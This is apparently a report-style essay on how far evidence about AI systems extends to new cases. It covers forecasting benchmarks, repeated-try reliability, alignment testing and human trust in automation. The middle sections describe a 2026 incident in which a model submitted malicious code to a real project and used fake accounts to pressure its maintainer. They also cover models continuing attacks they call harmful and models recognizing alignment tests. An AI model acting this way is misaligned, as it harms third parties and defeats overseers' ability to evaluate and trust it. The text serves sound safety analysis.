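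*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer-run civilizations compete. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen in later turns. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and continue playing to see what happens in that version.

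In a small trial, the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 on questions with conditional wording where nothing in the game had changed. When a civilization became a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so the conditional wording alone doesn't explain the poor result. Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations, and the game's simple computer players may be a poor guide to human politics. Alexander hopes only that the drop in skill from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in the game and in the world.

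### Distant and rare events

Scoring AI forecasts on long-range questions takes years. ForecastBench already asks the same dataset question for several dates, but by the time the ten-year forecasts can be scored, the models that made them will be long out of use. Testing today's models on ten-year questions from 2016 would be quicker, but their training data includes information about the decade that followed.

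The game gives faster results. Lee and colleagues found that nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. At the two longer ranges, the models did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, which means they were too confident. In a related analysis of forecasts of civilizations' treasuries, the model gave each outcome only a 10% chance of falling below a certain level. About half of the most distant outcomes fell below that level.

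Cassi and the other leaders of July 2026 were not among the nine models. The human trial had only ten participants, too few to show yet whether people's forecasts worsen as fast as the models' do. Across 30 models, rankings in the game correlated at 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench, so a good ForecastBench score only loosely predicted skill in the game.

Forecasts of rare events can be scored, but the usual average score gives little credit for predicting them well. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance of happening and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who gives the correct base rate for every question would get an average Brier score of 0.149, where lower is better. Predicting every rare event perfectly would lower that to 0.125, while a moderate improvement on the 50% questions would lower it to about 0.10. A benchmark would have to report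 rare events separately and ask a great many questions to include enough of them, but a simulation can generate as many as needed.

### Questions about AI and a changed society

Questions about AI progress are often easy to score within a year, so measuring decay mostly requires reporting their scores separately. Alexander writes that AI superforecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. One miss is weak evidence, but it fits human superforecasters' record and suggests that a bot that has learned to forecast like them may repeat their errors.

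Questions about whole societies over decades are the hardest to score. For example, no agreed test could settle how mass immigration will affect Western society. An experimenter could instead score forecasts of measurable parts of the question, such as wages or election results in a given year, but choosing those parts takes much of the judgement needed to answer the original question.

Other unusual questions have clear answers but no close precedent. Alexander asked the two commercial systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports that FutureSearch put the probability at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. Alexander's movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, but admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they contradicted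 a belief he cherished. The two systems' agreement adds little evidence, since such systems often use the same few underlying models. A better check would be to have them forecast many earlier steps, such as whether talks take place or a government funds the technology by a given date, and compare their errors with those of people who know the field.

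## Language models from tests to unsupervised work

A forecasting bot answers a question and leaves the decision to someone else, but companies also give language models whole jobs, such as writing and testing software for hours with nobody checking each step. Before handing over such a job, an operator needs to know whether the model can do it and whether it will stay within the limits set for it. Models are tested on both ability and conduct, but the conduct results are much harder to apply to new work.

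### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

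A typical top model answered about 76 of the 544 questions wrong at least once when it took the exam repeatedly. A single pass would have shown only 11 to 22 errors.

The single-try score is a weighted average like the one in the first section, with each question treated as its own type. It can hide differences between models, as in an imaginary case where four models each average 97% on one try at a 100-question test.

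| Where the errors fall | Right on one try | Right on all of ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 questions always wrong | 97% | 97% |
| 6 questions wrong half the time | 97% | 94% |
| 15 questions wrong one time in five | 97% | 87% |
| Every question wrong 3% of the time | 97% | 74% |

If someone's daily work consists of one of the six questions in the second row, a model with a 97% record is right only half the time for them. Repeating the test reveals this, and the size of the drop in the score roughly shows how widely the errors are spread. The fall to 86% in the real exam rules out the first row, where the model gets a few questions wrong every time and the rest right every time.

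*System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) reports that the model had near-perfect results on a mathematics exam but sometimes gave wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. A common remedy is to ask the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. If the wrong answers agree with each other, using five independent tries raises accuracy from 80% to 94% on a question the model usually gets right, but lowers it from 40% to 32% on one it usually gets wrong.

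Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how poorly it can perform. Their own 86% figure does not estimate everyday reliability, because they started from questions that a model had already failed. The breakdown of errors is more useful to an operator. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text, so a job that depends on reading pictures deserves separate checks.

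The floor matters more in long jobs because the model must be right many times in a row. At 97% accuracy per step, a 20-step job succeeds only 54% of the time if nothing catches the mistakes. Software agents can do better because they can try again when a test fails, but many other kinds of work have no such signal.

### Why good conduct is harder to extrapolate

Researchers call a model aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend. A record of conduct counts how often a model kept to its limits in tests, for example by not lying or damaging anything. The argument from such a record is that a model that behaved well in thousands of tests will also behave well with access to a company's servers. This assumes that the tests covered the situations that matter and that the model acts the same way at work as in tests.

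The first assumption is the familiar one that a good record on one type of case carries over to others. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed instance. That is a good record for research assistance, but it provides little evidence about what a model does when it can't finish a task within the rules.

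The second assumption is hardly an issue for the other systems covered so far. A sepsis score, for example, does not depend on whether the hospital is running a trial. But a language model's input can include signs that the situation is artificial, and those signs can change its behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes none of 100 tests, its chance of a clean record is about 1 in 38,000. If it recognizes 90 of them, only the other ten can reveal the misbehavior, and its chance of a clean record is 35%. Ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the formula in the first section. The tester would have to know which ten to count, but the model's output does not necessarily show which tests it recognized.

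Testers also can't safely put a model in the most dangerous real situations, such as controlling a working power grid. They have to simulate these situations, and the model may be able to tell from the simulation that it is being tested. The evidence therefore tends to be weakest for the situations where a failure would do the most harm.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, came upon real evidence by accident while measuring how well models could hack. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs,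 in ways that affected real people and organizations.

In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and AISI admitting that its own design choices had to some degree made the behaviour possible.

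In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other model runs and found no other cases as serious.

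The four incidents took place in seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. But when Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, including an exercise that could not be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two rates are compatible because hardly any of the 481 million transcripts can have involved a comparable opportunity. Only 9.2 million of them showed even a possible sign of internet access.

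Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. More tests of the usual kinds would not have helped. If the problem appeared in 80% of such exercises, two trials would have had a 96% chance of exposing it.

One of the four incidents also shows how little a single good outcome proves. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model kept attacking in most of the replays.

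Anthropic argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, and that the safeguards on its released models would add protection. The models also kept to their task, and Anthropic found no sign of wider goals. This is a reasonable defence of using Claude to draft a report, but a weaker one of giving it a long, unsupervised job with wide access and no permitted way to finish, because such a job shares with these cases a feature that Anthropic had not tested.

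### What a model answers and what it does

Asking a model what it would do takes much less time than watching it work for ten hours. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the worst July run in a simulator without internet access, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

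Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 tries. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 tries. (With so few tries, the true failure rate of that instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

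Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap.

Mythos 5's answers to an ethics questionnaire were a poor guide to its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have enough information about its training to check this.

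A model's explanations of its own conduct need the same caution. In July Anthropic described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied on those statements alone. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the run, without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely than the model had been during the run to interpret them as signs of a real system. The evidence was clear enough, but in the middle of the task the model's reasoning tended towards interpretations that allowed it to continue.

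### Scores from tests that models recognize

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July behaviour was a one-off. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party. When a model held back, they recorded the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
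|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look far better than it does, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognizing the test. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs, which would normally put its failure rate below about 1%. That limit applies to its work outside tests only if it would have acted the same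 way without suspecting a test.

Counting the suspicions that appear in a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show how often it recognizes a test either. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as at least partly an alignment test. Some of these answers may have been guesses prompted by the question, so the true rate of recognition during the task could lie anywhere between the rate of suspicion in its reasoning and 45%, or even outside that range.

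Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results from its tools as fabricated. A model might do things to an imaginary maintainer that it would not do to a real one, so 32% may be too high. That possibility offers little reassurance, because in the real incidents the models' reasoning described real people and systems as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as a simulation.

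The scores also depend heavily on who builds the test. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% in AISI's challenges. The two teams used different scenarios and did not count exactly the same actions, so both sets of results could be right. An operator who had seen only AISI's results would expect far fewer harmful actions than one who had seen only Anthropic's.

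### A low risk for a reason that expires

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score in AISI's challenges, but they shouldn't be trusted equally. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged an attack out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, which a more capable model may be able to overcome. The next two OpenAI models in the table attempted delivery in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may partly explain the rise. Attempts need not rise with capability, as the lower rates of the later Claude models show.

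The same distinction matters for much larger risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models as of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Part of its argument uses the track record of earlier Anthropic models as evidence that the newer ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing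 from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto it but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review is a skilled reading of Anthropic's argument but includes no independent measurements.

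A simple formula shows why limited capability is a temporary reason for trust:

expected catastrophes per year = opportunities × share in which the model attempts harm × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose a model has 10,000 opportunities a year to cause harm, attempts it in 1% of them, and succeeds in one attempt in 100,000. That gives 100 attempts a year and an expected one catastrophe per thousand years. If each new generation of models is ten times as likely to succeed, the expected rate after three generations is one a year, even though the models still attempt harm in only 1% of opportunities. The number of opportunities will probably grow too, as people hand over more work.

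The clean record does not help predict this. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% with the first generation and 100% with a perfectly behaved model. The likelihood ratio is 1.001, so the absence of catastrophes provides almost no information about how a model behaves. The hundred failed attempts provide a great deal of information about its behavior, which is a good reason to investigate an incident like the one in July as thoroughly as if it had succeeded.

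Limited capability does have an advantage as a reason for trust, because testers can usually measure what a model can do more directly than what it would do given the chance. But they have to repeat the measurement for every new model, and Anthropic says it could mislead them if models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes or if capabilities change suddenly with scale. The margin may already be shrinking in automated R&D. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

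### Whether trained conduct carries over

As models become more capable, more depends on whether developers can train good conduct that holds up in situations they did not train for. Kutasov and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that some training carries over to such situations. Working at Anthropic with older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though advising someone else is a different task from acting. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

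Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. So two models with equally good scores on the dilemmas can deserve different degrees of trust, depending on how they were trained. No one can tell the models apart from the scores alone, just as no one can tell from equal accuracy on held-out photographs which classifier relies on a misleading cue. Once developers have trained a model on one kind of test, a good score on it is mainly evidence of how the model does on that kind of test.

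The finding that reasons transfer better than examples is encouraging, but the evidence for it also comes from tests, and from older models. A model's actions can still differ from its answers, as when Mythos 5 gave sound answers about an attack and then went ahead with it. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training, and its newest models had the lowest rates. But it could not identify a single root cause of the bias in Mythos 5, so it can't be sure that it has removed the bias.

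In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave a more pessimistic general assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This admission is more credible because Anthropic would benefit commercially from the opposite conclusion. The assessment is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since some training can carry over well even if much of it does not.

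Anthropic has since added the missing kind of hacking exercise to its pre-release tests, which should help catch a repeat of the same failure, but it expects that other gaps remain. An operator who wants evidence about failures nobody has seen yet should ask how the model did on audits that its developer neither trained on nor used to choose between versions, and how closely those audits resembled the job.

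## Experiments on how people extend trust to new cases

No matter how good the evidence about a system is, people usually have to decide which new cases to trust it with. Psychologists have studied these decisions for decades, starting with pilots and factory operators. They have found that people can trust a system too much or too little, and that trusting a system equally in everything it does often causes both mistakes.

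### Why steady performance lowers checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

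After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. The researchers called this complacency. When monitoring the routine was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently in both conditions.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of this research, reports a related experiment in which the automation's reliability was constant. People who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent caught 53.4% of the failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. The people who said they trusted machines more were better at monitoring them, though they still missed almost half the failures.

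One explanation for complacency is that trust leads people to check less, and checking less leads them to trust more. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time and its user checks one output in ten. The user will see about one failure for every 500 outputs. If they count every unchecked output as a success, they will estimate the failure rate at 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

Critics suspected the result came from inexperienced participants or an unrealistically high number of failures. Lee and See report the same pattern in later experiments, both with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults.

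A more serious doubt is whether missing failures is always a mistake. Checking takes time away from other work, so a sensible person won't check everything. It is worth checking when

chance of failure × cost of missing a failure > cost of checking

If missing a failure is 500 times as bad as having to do a check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 0.2%. Relying on a system that fails 0.1% of the time without checking it is therefore a good decision on average. But if the system fails 5% of the time on one type of case, a person who knows only the average will skip those checks too, even though the expected harm from skipping each one is 25 times the burden of doing it.

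### Trust that is too coarse

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is what the person then does, and it can differ from trust. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on.

Reliance is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. The review describes two kinds of failure, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on a system where it is not good enough. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting a system that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

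Lee and See list three properties that trust needs if it is to guide reliance well:

- Calibration: the level of trust matches the system's capability.
- Resolution: large differences in capability produce large differences in trust.
- Specificity: trust is attached to a particular function of the system, and changes when the situation changes what the system can do.

Trust can be well calibrated overall and still lack specificity. The system in the first section was right 97.9% of the time, with 99% accuracy on routine cases and 45% on unusual ones. Someone who expects 97.9% accuracy on every type of case is right on average, but trusts the system slightly too little on routine cases and far too much on unusual ones.

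In simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But separate controllers are easy to tell apart. Trusting the same controller to different degrees in different situations is probably harder, because the user first has to notice that the situation has changed.

Trust also takes time to adjust. Lee and See describe experiments in which it changed roughly exponentially after a fault, with the largest effect at once and smaller effects afterwards. A simple version of such a rule is

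remaining gap = initial gap × e^(−n/τ)

where the gap is the difference between trust and the system's current reliability, n is the number of uses since conditions changed, and τ sets how slowly trust adapts. With an invented τ of 10, about 37% of the gap remains after ten uses, but 90% remains after one. An operator might adapt well to a week of fog and still meet a single odd case with almost all of their old trust.

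### What an accuracy figure does to trust

Developers often give a single accuracy figure for their software. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much such figures affect non-experts. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

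Some people heard nothing about the model's accuracy. Others heard that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large set of earlier cases. The figures were true because the team had built four models with these accuracies and picked 40 cases on which all four made the same predictions. People who heard 90% or 95% generally followed the model more often than those who heard a lower figure or none. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

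Halfway through the experiment, participants learned how they and the model had done on the first 20 cases. The model had got 80% right. After that, the model's stated accuracy still affected how often people switched to its answer, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation, down from about 6%.

In the second experiment, with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%. This difference still mattered after people saw the model get every case right, but had no detectable effect after they saw it get only 55% right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied how well the model did on the first 20 cases and then gave everyone identical predictions. People followed the model more if it had done better on the first 20 cases, whatever its stated accuracy.

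People can reasonably give weight to both figures. Sixteen right answers out of 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy of about 56% to 94%, and even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a failure rate of 14%. A figure from a large test should count for more than 20 cases if the test cases resemble the new ones, and for less if they don't.

But neither figure helps a user decide which of the model's predictions to accept, because a single figure raises or lowers trust in all of them. In the first experiment, every group saw the same predictions, so the extra trust from a higher stated accuracy can't have come from the cases themselves. The experiments did not test whether separate figures for different types of case would work better.

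### Judging one answer by another

People also form expectations of a system from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these expectations the human generalization function. It describes how a person who sees a model's answer to one question updates their belief about how well the model will answer another.

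To measure how people extend trust to new cases, researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections of AI tests, on subjects including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. The survey did not name any model, so a famous name couldn't influence the estimates.

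In a pilot, most random pairs of questions did not change people's confidence in the model. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, does little to raise their confidence in its arithmetic. The team therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of them. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

The changes in people's beliefs were fairly predictable. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly told them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the model's earlier answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers have more influence than right ones. On random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that someone would change their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one.

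These habits come from experience with people, whose abilities tend to go together. A person who can track which football players have swapped positions can usually do it again with the positions renamed. One of the models, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, got one such puzzle right and a nearly identical one wrong. It also solved a problem about consumer spending but failed at basic arithmetic. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

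#### How a better model can give worse results

Vafa and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy in use depends on which questions people give it:

accuracy in use = sum over all questions (share of use × 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong)

This is the weighted average from the first section, except that the shares now depend on what people believe about the model. The paper's example compares two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem may assume that it can do all mathematics.

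Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The user gives the second model every question and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model is more useful if a wrong answer does no harm, but the user is better off with the first if a wrong answer does more damage than a right one does good.

To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. A person who demands more certainty before using a model is treating errors as more costly, so the score gives errors more weight as the required certainty rises. A higher score is better. These are the results for four of the models:

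| Model | 50% certainty required | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when errors and successes counted equally and worst when errors were weighted most heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence, because their right answers raise people's expectations even on questions the models will get wrong.

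The reversal is small, though. At 99%, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, and each score comes from 500 random pairs of questions, so some of the gap may be noise. The scores also depend on BERT's estimates of what people would believe, and nobody in the survey actually used a model for a task.

A larger effect in the table is that all eight models score below 0.5 when errors are weighted heavily. Someone who gave each question a 50% chance of being answered correctly would score 0.5 in every column. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on the questions a model gets wrong, and the scores imply that people gave the model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right (about 63% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, if GPT-4 answers most of the questions correctly).

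The score also leaves out how many errors each model makes. Suppose GPT-4 gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and a weaker model gets 60 wrong, and people rely on the answers in proportion to how confident they are in them. They would accept about 13 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 37 from the weaker model. So the table is evidence that people find a stronger model's errors slightly harder to foresee, but it doesn't show that the stronger model would do more harm.

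These models are now several generations old. The findings about people may last longer than the scores, although Vafa and colleagues think people's expectations will change as they learn more about language models. Newer models still have gaps that a user would not expect. On the exam of easy questions in the previous section, the best models of November 2026 made most of their errors by misreading pictures. Someone who has just watched a model write a difficult program could easily assume that it can read a simple chart.

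### Learning where a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could, with enough practice, learn where a system fails instead of guessing. In a game set on a factory line, an AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Players could accept its answer or press a button to get the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

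Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. In one version, it failed on every small circle and on nothing else. One player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. After losing money on small blue circles, the player learned to override Marvin on those too, but then trusted it again on a small red one. After about 45 rounds, the player had worked out that colour didn't matter and made few mistakes from then on.

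Players generally improved with practice, but how much depended on the pattern of errors:

- They earned less when two separate rules described the errors, such as "red squares and small circles", than when one did.
- They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.
- When Marvin failed on most, but not all, of the objects that fitted a rule, players still learned, and the share making the right choice rose towards 100%.
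- When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share making the right choice stayed close to 50%.

The last result partly reflects the payoffs. Where Marvin was right 85% of the time, accepting its answer earned an average of only one cent, so players had little reason to learn to trust it there. The team also hired just 25 people for each version. It dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. Players also found out after every choice whether it had been right, which rarely happens in a hospital or an office.

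Still, the results suggest that the most accurate system isn't always the best one to work with. Suppose a user gets 98% of cases right when working alone. One system is 90% accurate and makes all its errors on a type of case that the user can recognize, while another is 95% accurate but makes scattered errors. With the first system, the user can take over those cases, and together they get 99.8% right. With the second, the user can't tell which answers to reject, so accepting them all gives 95% and ignoring the system gives 98%.

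#### When an update moves the errors

What people have learned about a system's errors can become wrong when the system changes. Bansal and colleagues summarize an earlier study in which they found that an update can make a system more accurate but make the person and system perform worse together. They call an update backward compatible to the extent that the new version still gets right what the old one got right.

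Suppose the developer replaces the 90% system above with a version that is 95% accurate. The new version handles the old bad type perfectly, but in every 100 cases it gets five wrong that the old version got right. The user still takes over the old bad type, where the system no longer needs help, and accepts its answers on everything else. Their combined accuracy falls from 99.8% to 94.8%.

The new version still handles correctly 85 of every 90 cases that the old one got right, or 94%. The loss comes from the other 6%, where users had good reason to stop checking. Waymo's school-bus fault was of this kind, since it appeared with a software release in a situation that older versions had handled. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers train new versions to avoid adding errors on cases where users have learned to trust the old one. When that isn't possible, listing the types of case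 that got worse would help users more than reporting the new overall accuracy.

### Losing trust after one error

Besides trusting systems too much, people also give up on good ones too quickly. Yin and colleagues cite experiments on this "algorithm aversion", in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than people did. The aversion is not general, since in another experiment they cite, people trusted predictions about matters such as music popularity more when they believed the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

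Lee and See found that a system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it. They also found that when a system starts out unreliable and improves, people trust and use it less than its later reliability would justify. Distrust can also sustain itself. Someone who has stopped using an automatic pump controller doesn't see how well it would have worked, so has no reason to return to it.

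A strong reaction to one error can be rational. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be good, with 95% of its answers right, or poor, with 60% right. After one right answer, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 61%. After one wrong answer, it falls to 11%. When most answers are right, an error carries much more information than a success. People go wrong when they apply that information to every type of case or forget how often the alternative fails.

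The system from the first section shows what this mistake costs. In 10,000 cases, it makes 98 errors on the routine ones and 110 on the 200 unusual ones. Suppose its user is right 95% of the time on any case. The results are:

- trusting the system with everything: 208 errors;
- abandoning it after one bad failure: 500 errors;
- taking over only the unusual cases: about 108 errors.

Someone who switches from the first choice to the second corrects their excessive trust in 2% of the cases, but also withdraws justified trust from the other 98%.

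Expectations affect how people respond to errors. Lee and See report that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't. In the speed-dating experiments, people seemed to trust the model more after learning that it had outperformed them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A developer who advertises a high accuracy figure from easy cases may therefore get too much trust at first and too little later.

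Trust also depends on whether people can predict the errors. In the research that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large but constant one. People continued to rely on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. Telling users where a system fails can therefore protect their trust in the rest of it.

### Displays and training that have helped

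Case-by-case reliance improved most clearly in the factory game. When errors followed one simple rule and players got immediate feedback, the share making the right choice approached 100%, compared with about 50% when errors were scattered. This is a best case, because the objects had only a few features and the same rule applied throughout.

Lee and See describe several other methods that worked, though they give the direction of the effects and not their size:

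- In a flight simulator, taking over a monitoring task by hand for ten minutes made people substantially better at catching the automation's failures afterwards.
- Training air traffic controllers on how the reliability of their decision aids varied with the situation made their trust more appropriate.
- Pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft movements was not fully reliable divided their attention better between the tool and the raw data.
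- When a display showed more and less reliable sources at different levels of brightness, people gave more weight to the reliable ones.

The first of these works against complacency in general, while the controllers' training and the brightness display also help people tell good information from bad. Users of the brightness display don't have to remember anything, but its designer has to know how reliable each source is.

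Other displays raise trust without making it more accurate. People relied more on a system that pointed out possible targets when the images were more realistic, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Websites seem more credible when they list a physical address and include photographs of the organization. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust, and to show users how a system's past performance depended on the situation. A sepsis warning, for example, could show how often past alerts were right for patients admitted from the emergency department, and how many alerts that figure is based on. If the system had never been used on a type of patient, the display would have no figure, and a nurse would know to check.

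## Setting trust by type of case

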